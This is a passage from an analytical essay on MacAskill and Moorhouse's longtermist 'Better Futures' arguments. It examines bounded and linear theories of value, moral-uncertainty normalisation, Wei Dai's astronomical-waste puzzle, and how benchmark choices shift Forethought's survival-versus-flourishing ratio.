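A ceiling could instead apply only to the difference humanity makes, whatever happens elsewhere. It would also have to be fairly low, because value would be close to linear again if the ceiling were far above anything humanity could achieve.

MacAskill and Moorhouse object that these views can prefer an option that is worse for the universe. For example, suppose aliens are equally likely to have no happy planets or two, and the halving rule applies only to humanity's planets. Plan A settles two planets in either case. Plan B settles five if the aliens have none and one if they have two.

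| | Planets in the universe | Average value of humanity's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 2 or 4, equally likely | 75 |
| Plan B | 3 or 5, equally likely | 73.4 |

The view violates stochastic dominance because it ranks Plan A above Plan B, even though Plan B gives the universe a better set of chances.

Someone who accepts this drawback still has to decide how to combine good things, such as happy lives, with bad ones, such as lives of suffering. They could apply the ceiling to the goods and a matching floor to the bads, then add the results. Or they could subtract the bads from the goods and then apply the ceiling to what is left.

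Suppose that common-sense utopia gets halfway to the ceiling, and that each further star system used equally well closes half of the remaining gap. Suppose also that common-sense utopia and the flourishing Milky Way contain nothing bad. The table compares these two futures with a third, in which people use every star in the affectable universe perfectly, except that one part in a million is as bad as the rest is good.

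| View | Common-sense utopia | Flourishing Milky Way | Every galaxy, one part in a million bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10⁻²² | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 99.9998% |
| Low ceiling, goods and bads counted separately | 50% | almost 100% | almost 0% |
| Low ceiling, goods and bads counted jointly | 50% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

If the affectable universe turned out to have twice as many galaxies, the scores of common-sense utopia and the flourishing Milky Way would halve on the linear view but would not change noticeably on either bounded view.

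### Counting goods and bads separately

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider separate counting the more natural method, but it makes a large civilisation's score depend on eliminating almost everything bad. Across 10²² stars, if one part in 10²² is bad, that amounts to one star system's worth of bad. If one system's worth of good gets at least halfway to the ceiling, one system's worth of bad gets at least halfway to the floor. The score is then at most 100% − 50% = 50%. With two systems' worth of bad, it falls to 25% in the halving example.

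They compare one part in 10²² to today's world, with its $400 trillion of wealth, spending less than a ten-millionth of a cent on bad things. (It comes to about four millionths of a cent, so they probably meant a ten-millionth of a dollar.)

If the worst futures are much worse than the best futures are good, even less would be enough to spoil a civilisation. A floor on value also has the strange implication that, once a world is close to it, a small good could justify any amount of extra suffering, because making the world vastly worse barely lowers its value. But without a floor, the bads in a large civilisation could outweigh any amount of good.

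This view isn't fussy about small civilisations, however. In the halving example, a civilisation of ten star systems that is one part in a thousand bad would score about 99%, while one spanning every galaxy with the same proportion of bads would score almost 0%. On this view, mostly-great futures are therefore rare only if humanity is likely to expand, as Forethought expects. Being able to reach more galaxies barely raises the benchmark but makes it much easier to miss.

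### Counting them jointly

Joint counting is probably easygoing. A civilisation spread across all the galaxies could devote a tenth of its resources to bad things and still come close to the upper limit on value, because the remaining good would be so large.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's main objection is that it seems strange for a tiny change in the overall balance of goods and bads to matter so much. Suppose a million galaxies of bads exactly cancel out some number of galaxies of goods, so the future is equal in value to extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would then make the future mostly great.

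A defender could reply that if the goods and bads cancel exactly, adding a common-sense utopia to them should be worth as much as adding it to an empty universe. Linear views also let vast amounts of good and bad cancel out, so anyone who objects to the cancelling has to object to those views too. This is a good answer when the cancelling is exact, but joint counting still has the odd implication that, among very large futures, almost all that matters is whether the goods outweigh the bads, not by how much.

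The other objection is that joint counting might imply that human extinction is preferable to survival. If there is a ceiling on good but no floor for bad, a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one. For example, if the best future is worth 1 and the worst is worth −10,000, a 0.01% chance of the worst cancels out the near certainty of the best. Adding a floor creates a different problem, because when things are already very bad, the view would justify a 50–50 gamble between cancelling out the existing harm and making things vastly worse.

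Defenders could answer that extreme caution is reasonable if the worst futures are 10,000 times as bad as the best are good. As MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge, extinction might also be no safer, because aliens could settle the same galaxies and do worse. The stochastic dominance problem is harder to answer. A defender would have to say that we should judge humanity by what it adds, as we might judge a government by what it does for its own country.

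MacAskill and Moorhouse also stress that joint counting with a low ceiling covers only a small part of the range of possible views. But how small a part it covers doesn't tell us how likely it is to be right. If the intuition that common-sense utopia is close to the best possible future deserves a lot of weight, so does a view that preserves it. They have shown that keeping this intuition has serious drawbacks, but people who hold linear views have to explain the intuition away and also accept the 0.001% gamble.

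### An average of 0.533

People unsure which theory is right might want to average the scores. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example with three utilitarian theories, each with a one-third chance of being correct. The theory with only a ceiling counts goods and bads together.

| Theory | Worst feasible future | Extinction | Common-sense utopia | Best feasible future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
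| Ceiling and floor | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Ceiling only | −10,000 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

The average for common-sense utopia is (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3, or about 0.533. Common-sense utopia would then be as good as a gamble with a 53% chance of the best feasible future and a 47% chance of extinction.

This result comes from setting extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 for every theory. The two bounded theories contribute 1.6 / 3 to the average regardless of the value under the linear theory, so the average would still be about 0.533 if the reachable universe were a trillion times larger.

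The zeros and ones are a choice of units, like Celsius or Fahrenheit for temperature. Multiplying all of a theory's values by the same positive number doesn't change how it ranks gambles. Suppose we instead assume that common-sense utopia is better than extinction by the same amount on all three theories. We then multiply the linear theory's values by 8,000, which makes common-sense utopia worth 0.8 on every theory and the linear theory's best feasible future worth 8,000. With the same theories and the same probabilities, the average best feasible future is now worth about 2,667, so common-sense utopia scores 0.8 / 2,667, or 0.03%.

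MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the method that gives 0.533 because it reduces the linear theory's influence when the universe turns out to be larger. If astronomers discovered that the affectable universe is a billion times larger than they thought, the linear theory's best feasible future would be a billion times better but would still get the value 1. Saving a planet would then count for a billionth of what it did before on the linear theory, and for about the same as before on a theory with a low ceiling. Someone deciding whether to save that planet would have to give the linear theory a billionth of its earlier weight. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this absurd, since discovering that more is at stake shouldn't make people disregard a theory on which scale matters.

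### Equal influence or matching reasons?

Cotton-Barratt, MAcAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, start from the idea that equally probable theories should have an "equal say" over decisions. They reject doing this by giving every theory the same distance between its best and worst options. Suppose Sophie is almost sure of a utilitarian theory whose value runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, but gives a 0.000001% chance to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. If the two ranges are set equal, a lie is as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first. In expectation, lying is then as bad as a hundred lives of agony, so under this method Sophie shouldn't lie to a murderer to save her family.

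They prefer to give each theory the same variance, a measure of how widely its values spread around their average. A theory that rates all options equally can't affect any decision, and a theory's standard deviation (the square root of its variance) measures how far it is from rating them equally. If one theory values two options at 3 and 4 while another values them at −4 and 1, their standard deviations are 0.5 and 2.5, so the method multiplies the first theory's values by five.

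The variance covers all the options someone might ever face, weighted by how likely they seemed before any evidence. Later evidence about the universe therefore doesn't change the weights, which avoids the billionfold problem.

But the weights do depend on which universes seemed possible at the start. Suppose there was a 1% chance of a universe with a million times as much at stake as ours. On a linear theory, options in a universe like ours are equally likely to be worth 1 or −1, and options in the larger one a million or minus a million. The standard deviation is

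√(0.99 × 1² + 0.01 × 1,000,000²) ≈ 100,000

After normalisation, the linear theory's stakes in our universe count for 1/100,000 as much as they would if a larger universe had never been possible. Under a theory with a low ceiling on value, the stakes might be similar in both universes, and normalisation would then barely reduce their weight. If a universe could be arbitrarily large, the variance could be infinite, and the method would not produce a result.

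As an alternative, *No Easy Eutopia* compares theories in pairs, using a future to which both theories assign the same value. The linear theory and the theory with only a ceiling both count bad things without limit, so MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that they assign the same value to the worst future. The two bounded theories have the same ceiling, so they assign the same value to the best future. To satisfy both conditions, we have to multiply the linear theory's values by 10,000.

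They test these methods on two options. The safe one has a 5% chance of the best future, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious one has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. Treating dystopia as the worst feasible future and using the values above gives these averages, where 1 is the value of the bounded theories' best future:

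| | Extinction at 0, best future at 1 | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Score of common-sense utopia | 53% | 0.03% |
| Value of the safe option | 0.53 | 167 |
| Value of the ambitious option | −333 | 1,667 |

If extinction is set at 0 and the best future at 1, the ambitious option is far worse than extinction, because the theory with a ceiling but no floor gives dystopia a very large negative value. With pairwise comparison, the ambitious option is ten times better than the safe one, because the possible gain under the linear theory is now 10,000 times as large. MacAskill and Moorhouse use variance normalisation with their own assumptions, and find the safe option only slightly more attractive than the ambitious one.

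They conclude that the linear theory should usually have the most influence over choices between good futures, since it has more at stake than the bounded theories under both variance normalisation and pairwise comparison. This conclusion is less secure than it sounds, because the variance result depends on the starting probabilities and the pairwise result depends on where two theories are assumed to agree. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show how much the point of agreement can matter, using average and total utilitarianism. Total utilitarianism decides almost every real choice about population if the two are assumed to agree about worlds with one person, but average utilitarianism does if they are assumed to agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people.

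Cotton-Barratt and colleagues only tentatively recommend variance. A collaborator on the project writes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that "in a certain sense, this work failed", because it didn't produce a clear winner. Someone unsure between linear and bounded theories therefore can't determine how much distant galaxies matter just by assigning each theory a probability.

### Is our universe too small to care about?

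Most of these arguments treat the affectable universe as enormous. In a 2014 post, *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?*, Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory, compares it with what might have been possible. People once thought the universe might support unlimited computation, but the best estimate is now a finite amount, which Dai puts at around 10¹²⁰ operations.

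He imagines a deal made before anyone knew this. Tom is a total utilitarian and Eve cares only about herself. They think there is a 50% chance that the universe can support 10¹²⁰ operations, and a 50% chance that it can support a number far too large to write out. Tom agrees to give Eve his $1 million if the universe is small, and Eve agrees to give Tom $100,000 if it is large. Tom is happy with this because a dollar could do much more good in the larger universe.

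Dai then applies the same reasoning to a single person who is unsure about morality. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord have suggested that such a person imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what they decide.

Suppose a linear theory and a theory on which scale doesn't matter each have half the votes. The universe is equally likely to hold 1 unit of resources or 1,000. Without a deal, each theory controls half the resources, and the linear theory's expected amount is 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1,000), or about 250 units. If it trades all its votes in the small universe for 90% control of the large one, that amount rises to 450. The other theory gains as well, since its average share rises from 50% to 55%.

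The universe then turns out to be small, and the linear theory has no votes left. If we should act as though our moral theories had made this deal, we should stop caring how many galaxies go to waste. On this argument, discovering that our universe is finite reduces the influence of the theories on which its size matters most. Forethought mentions a similar objection in a footnote to its claim that linear theories have the most at stake.

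Dai raises this as a puzzle rather than a recommendation, and says that he still seems to care about astronomical waste. An obvious objection is that nobody made the deal. Decision theorists disagree about whether we should keep agreements that we would have made but didn't. But without such deals, a person can end up with a policy that is worse, according to every theory they take seriously, than another one they could have had.

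In a follow-up, *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), Dai accepts that a total utilitarian might reject the argument "for various reasons". He suggests they could instead look for ways to influence larger universes, for example if ours is a simulation running inside one.

The argument also assumes that we know our universe is small. If dark energy eventually weakens enough, a civilisation might be able to compute for ever, and the deal would give the linear theory more influence in exactly that case. Someone who accepted the deal would have little reason to worry about wasting a finite number of galaxies, but a strong reason to care about anything that would matter if the universe allowed unlimited computation.

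## How do the headline numbers move, and does any decision move with them?

Common-sense utopia has a hundred billion people alive at any time. The table shows its score against five benchmarks, with every life counted equally except on the bounded view.

| Benchmark | Score of common-sense utopia |
|---|---|
| Common-sense utopia itself, if Earth is the limit and can support nothing better | 100% |
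| Best feasible future on an illustrative bounded view | 80% |
| 10²³ biological people around the stars of the Virgo Supercluster | 10⁻¹² |
| 10³⁸ digital minds powered by the same stars | 10⁻²⁷ |
| 10⁴⁶ lives per century, from the estimate based on entropy | 10⁻³⁵ |

The three largest populations are from Bostrom's 2003 paper, and MacAskill and Moorhouse chose the 80% only as an example. The score falls by a factor of 10³⁵ from the top of the table to the bottom, although the hundred billion people are equally happy and free in every row. A score of 10⁻³⁵ makes a wonderful world sound barren, which illustrates Moorhouse's "missing mood".

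If common-sense utopia is what survival would bring, preventing extinction is also worth just as much in every row.

### Why did MacAskill raise his estimate?

In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected score of a surviving future below 1%. He raised his estimate to closer to 10% after hearing some of the arguments in *Convergence and Compromise*, then lowered it a little, to between 5% and 10%, after Forethought analysed them in more depth.

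The arguments that raised the figure are mostly about minorities who might work out what is best and achieve much of it through trade, without having to persuade a majority.

How much trade helps depends on the theory of value and on whether people can prevent threats. If they can, Forethought expects trade to produce a mostly-great future on every kind of view it considers except linear ones. If people spend even a small but meaningful share of resources on carrying out threats, it thinks a mostly-great future is likely only on views that have a ceiling on value, count goods and bads jointly, and don't give bads much extra weight.

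Forethought is less hopeful that people will reach a mostly-great future without anyone aiming for it. People who cared mainly about their own wealth have made the whole world far richer, which is a precedent of sorts. But someone who wants to own as many books as possible will probably end up with more books than someone who only wants to be well read. Similarly, people who value knowledge or complex life for its own sake will probably create more of it than people who value it only as a means to something else.

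These are all reasons to change E, the expected value given survival. If MacAskill's benchmark stayed the same, going from 1% to 10% means he now thinks survival is worth ten times as much, and so extinction would be ten times as great a loss. Dividing the benchmark by ten would have raised the score just as much without making extinction any worse. We can therefore learn little from a revised score until we know whether E or the benchmark changed.

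### Where does the 36 come from?

*The Basic Case for Better Futures*, Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) to its essay series, uses a simple model:

expected value of the future ≈ S × F

Here S is the chance of surviving this century and F is the expected score of a surviving future. Futures that don't count as surviving add so little value that the model leaves them out.

Humanity might also survive this century and die out in a later one. Forethought assumes that we can't affect that later risk. On that assumption, the risk reduces the value of every option by the same proportion, so it doesn't change which option is best and the model can omit it.

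Forethought illustrates the model with an 80% chance of survival (S) and a future worth 10% of the benchmark if we survive (F), figures close to MacAskill's own views. The expected value of the future is then 8% of the benchmark. Completely solving the problem of survival would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Completely solving the problem of flourishing would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points. On these numbers, non-flourishing is 36 times as large a problem as non-survival.

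The ratio is very sensitive to both inputs. Forethought calculates a ratio of 1.9 when S is 65% and F is 50%, and 9,801 when S is 99% and F is 1%. Forethought itself judges non-flourishing to be the larger problem by a factor of about 100.

### What happens to the 36 when the benchmark moves?

In units of value, humanity loses (1 − S) × E in expectation because it might not survive, and S × (V* − E) because surviving futures fall short of the benchmark. Dividing the second loss by the first gives

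ratio = [S / (1 − S)] × (V* / E − 1)

If S is 80%, E is 10 units and the benchmark is 100 units, this is 4 × 9 = 36. In the next table, only the benchmark changes.

| | Benchmark of 20 units | 100 units | 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score given survival (F) | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| Gain from solving non-flourishing, relative to non-survival | 4 | 36 | 396 |
| Gain from one percentage point of F, relative to one point of S | 1.6 | 8 | 80 |
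| Gain from one extra unit of E, relative to one point of S | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Gain from removing all the extinction risk | 2 units | 2 units | 2 units |
| Rise in E that would be just as good | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The ratio falls from 36 to 4 if the benchmark is five times lower, and rises to 396 if it is ten times higher. MacAskill's earlier score of 1% would also have given 396 at the same S, so a tenfold change in the benchmark can move the ratio as much as his change of mind did.

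The claim that non-flourishing is the larger problem is less fragile than the claim that it is 36 times larger. The first claim holds whenever F is lower than S, which with these numbers means any benchmark above 12.5 units.

The ratio can change much more under the assumptions in the first table. If S is 80% and everyone who survives gets common-sense utopia, the ratio is 0 if Earth is the limit, 1 on the illustrative bounded view, and about four trillion if the limit is 10²³ biological people.

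### Could the ratio be astronomically large?

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* argues that MacAskill understates the implications of his reasoning. If the value of the future is the product of hundreds of factors, its expected value might be only 10⁻²⁰ of the value of a near-best future. Work on flourishing could then be more important than work on survival, even if progress on flourishing were extremely hard.

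The size of this effect depends heavily on the benchmark. In Forethought's model of multiplied factors, each factor halves the expected value, so 66 factors reduce it to about 10⁻²⁰ of the value of a perfect future. But futures at the 99.99th percentile are then also extremely poor compared with a perfect one. Measured against that percentile, the expected score is about 0.3%, and with an S of 80% the ratio is roughly 1,400.

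With 200 factors, the expected value is hundreds of thousands of times the benchmark, because nearly all of it comes from futures too rare to affect the percentile that sets the benchmark. V* / E is then almost zero and the ratio is about −4, so the model implies that bringing every surviving future to the benchmark would be a disaster. The critic's conclusion follows if the benchmark is a perfect future, but it reverses if the benchmark is Forethought's percentile.

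### What does removing all the risk equal?

Forethought also claims that, with an S of 80%, raising F from 10% to 12.5% would be as good as removing all the risk of not surviving. This claim doesn't depend on the benchmark. Removing the risk raises the expected value from S × E to E. Getting the same gain without reducing the risk requires raising E to E / S, a 25% increase when S is 80%. The required increase would be only about 1% if S were 99%, and 100% if S were 50%.

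This result does depend on the zero point, because it measures E from extinction. Suppose aliens would make the universe worth 5 units without us, so surviving adds only 5 of the original 10. Removing the risk would then be worth 1 unit instead of 2. Raising what surviving adds by 25%, which is 12.5% of the original 10 units, would produce the same gain.

It also assumes that the futures we might save from extinction are as good, on average, as the others. Forethought doubts this. In its example, the world is equally likely to be well run, with an F of 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with an F of 1% and a 38% risk. F averages 10% and the risk averages 20%.

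Now suppose we learn that we have prevented a catastrophe. There is a 95% chance that the world is badly run, since that is where most catastrophes would happen. The expected F of the world we have saved is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%

Preventing catastrophes is therefore worth only about a fifth as much as we would estimate from the average F of 10%. Removing all the risk in this example would raise the expected value from 9.62% of the benchmark to 10%. Making every surviving future 4% better would add about as much expected value, so the 25% figure is far too high here. None of this depends on the benchmark, as long as we use the same one for both kinds of world.

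An argument in the other direction is that the worlds most at risk from AI might be those where computation can produce the most value. Forethought thinks the case for a lower F is stronger, but calls this debatable. In a footnote to *Supplement*, a republished version of the same essay, MacAskill (2026) raises the possibility that worlds with a high risk of extinction also have a high risk of threats and vast suffering. Saving them could then be bad in expectation, even if the future as a whole is better than extinction.

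### Which futures count as surviving?

The ratio formula assumes that S stays fixed when the benchmark changes. S may change under Forethought's definition, because a future counts as surviving only if it scores more than 0.1 percentage points from zero. This is why a permanently flourishing Milky Way can be an existential catastrophe on a linear view.

A smaller example shows how much this can matter. Suppose each galaxy is worth 1 unit, and there is a 20% chance of extinction, a 72% chance that humanity permanently settles only the Milky Way, and an 8% chance that it settles 500 galaxies.

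| | Benchmark of 500 galaxies | Benchmark of 5,000 galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the Milky Way future | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Does it count as surviving? | Yes | No |
| S | 80% | 8% |
| F | 10% | 10% |
| Size of non-flourishing, relative to non-survival | 35 | 0.8 |

(The last column ignores the small chance of reaching 5,000 galaxies, which would hardly affect the result.)

If S had stayed fixed, a tenfold rise in the benchmark would have increased the ratio from 35 to almost 400. But S also changes, and the ratio falls below 1. The Milky Way future has moved from one category to the other, so the chance of getting stuck there now counts as part of the problem of survival.

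MacAskill considered separating futures that humans control from futures that they don't, but rejected this because the boundary is very blurry and a future that humans don't control could still have considerable value. He also thinks some people should be trying to improve those futures. Forethought's boundary at least counts typical AI takeovers, which would destroy almost all value, as not surviving. It would do this more reliably if it were a fixed amount of value, because a new benchmark then wouldn't change which futures count as surviving.

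### Does the benchmark change which project is best?

Suppose the chance of survival (S) is 80%, the average value of a surviving future (E) is 10 units, and a donor can pay for one of two projects. The first would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, which is worth 0.1 units. The second would make surviving futures better by an average of 0.5 units, which is worth 0.4 units after allowing for the 20% chance that nobody survives. The second project is four times as good whether the benchmark is 20 units or 1,000.

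The donor could easily get a different answer by starting from percentages. Suppose an adviser says each project would solve 1% of its problem. Solving 1% of the survival problem is worth 0.02 units whatever the benchmark, while solving 1% of the flourishing problem is worth 0.08 units if the benchmark is 20, 0.72 if it is 100, and 7.92 if it is 1,000.

If the adviser knows what the flourishing project would achieve, the percentage of the gap it closes has to fall as the benchmark rises. A project that adds 0.5 units to E closes about 0.56% of the gap to a benchmark of 100 units, but only 0.05% of the gap to one of 1,000. Raising the benchmark while keeping the old percentage would overstate what the project achieves.

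Forethought risks something similar when it compares causes by scale, neglectedness and tractability. It guesses that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival but also 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two factors roughly cancel out. Its estimate of scale then favors flourishing, although it concludes only that the two causes are at least roughly comparable.

Neglectedness depends on how much money and labour people already spend, not on the benchmark. As evidence of it, Forethought points out that people have strong selfish reasons to prevent extinction. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, Americans would pay more than $1 trillion for a 0.1 percentage point reduction in the chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. Very few people care as much about whether distant galaxies are put to their best use.

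Tractability is harder to separate from the benchmark. Forethought argues that tractability rarely varies by more than a factor of about 100 between problems that people can make any progress on. If doubling the resources spent on a typical problem solves 10% of it, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for the same progress. A single doubling would solve nearly all of a problem ten times more tractable, and Forethought thinks that few large, neglected problems are that easy.

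This is a reasonable rule of thumb for a problem with a natural end, such as eradicating a disease. It works less well for flourishing, where the end depends on the benchmark. If E is at 10 units, solving 10% of the problem means adding 9 units when the benchmark is 100 and 99 units when it is 1,000, but the same doubling of resources can't add both amounts. A larger reachable universe can make the problem larger without making the work more productive.

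It would be better to ask how much a particular project would change E, and the remaining evidence on tractability bears on that. Many proposals for improving the future need international regulation, whereas a single foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic. Work on governing distant galaxies might also be irrelevant by the time anyone can reach them. But a decade ago, preventing an AI takeover looked almost impossible to work on, and now dozens of organisations work on it. Forethought says that if its case for work on flourishing fails, tractability is probably the reason.

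Learning that the universe is larger than assumed can still change a decision if it changes what a project would achieve. If every surviving civilisation will use the extra galaxies, E rises too, and so does the value of preventing extinction. If nobody will use them without better institutions, work on those institutions becomes more valuable. But if no available project affects whether anyone uses them, only the scores change. The benchmark can also affect a decision when someone averages scores across moral theories, because it then helps determine how much influence each theory has.

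### Should we only try to prevent catastrophe?

Under Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, people who want to do the most good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that following this rule could make the future worse.

In its main example, terrorists could soon use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also make every later period 5% less valuable by reducing diversity and increasing authoritarian control. If a future with neither extinction nor the government is worth 100 units, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. Under Maxipok, creating the government is still the right choice.

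Forethought divides an action's impact into two parts:

impact = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript 0 marks values without the action, and 1 marks values with it. The world government adds 0.01 × 100 = 1 unit by making survival more likely and removes 1 × 5 = 5 units by making surviving futures worse, for a net change of −4 units.

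V* isn't in this formula, but it can affect what counts as a catastrophe. An action that raises the chance of settling 500 galaxies by one percentage point, and lowers the chance of getting stuck in the Milky Way by the same amount, adds about 5 units. Under Maxipok, the action is worth taking only if getting stuck in the Milky Way counts as a catastrophe, because otherwise it improves a surviving future without making survival more likely. Some of the apparent disagreement between Maxipok and work on flourishing is therefore about which futures count as catastrophes.

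The main defence of Maxipok is a claim that Forethought calls Dichotomy. According to this claim, almost all likely futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and no action can produce anything in between. If so, all we can do is make the high-value group more likely. Bostrom was more cautious, and wrote that the concept of existential risk is less useful if plausible futures vary continuously in value.

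One argument for Dichotomy is that any fairly good civilisation will eventually become a near-best one, and another is that value has a low ceiling. Forethought objects to both, citing doubts it raises elsewhere about moral convergence and bounded views.

A third argument relies on "extremity of the best", the view that the best use of resources is more than 1,000 times as good as the average of the other valuable uses people are likely to choose. A civilisation that didn't choose the best use would then achieve almost nothing by comparison.

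Forethought is agnostic about this. It points out that nearly all possible arrangements of matter are worthless, but that the likely ones may not be, just as almost no possible arrangement of metal is a working car, yet General Motors makes cars. Our sense of brightness, loudness and weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, and if pleasure works the same way, extreme pleasures may be hard to produce. But we didn't evolve to be happy. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within minutes but can't gain nearly as much in that time, which might explain why our worst pains seem stronger than our greatest joys. Other kinds of mind might not have this limit.

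Even if the best use is 1,000 times better, people might divide the resources. If a group that chose the best use controlled 30% of them, the future would achieve about 30% of the value possible if all of them went to that use. Raising the group's share to 31% would make the future better without preventing any catastrophe. This seems to be Forethought's strongest objection to Dichotomy, because it assumes only a lasting division of resources and some way to influence that division.

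A defender of Maxipok might reply that small improvements don't last. In the world government example, suppose value is spread evenly over time and the 5% loss affects only the first tenth of the future. The government would then lose 0.5 units of value and save about 1, so Maxipok would be right.

Forethought answers that some changes this century could last as long as civilisation does. AI systems could copy themselves exactly and enforce a constitution indefinitely. Star systems may also be much easier to defend than to attack, so whoever settles them first might keep them. Forethought adds that if only extinction had lasting effects, the right rule would be to keep alive some civilisation that began on Earth. That rule would give little reason to prevent an AI takeover, since the AI systems might continue as a civilisation of their own.

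Forethought recommends working on "grand challenges" instead of following Maxipok. It defines these as events where the surrounding decisions change the expected value of life from Earth by at least 0.1%. If that expected value is 8 units, the threshold is 0.008 units, whatever the benchmark. Forethought also sets its boundary for survival at 0.1%, but of the benchmark, so the boundary would be 0.02 units with a benchmark of 20 and a billion units with a benchmark of a trillion.
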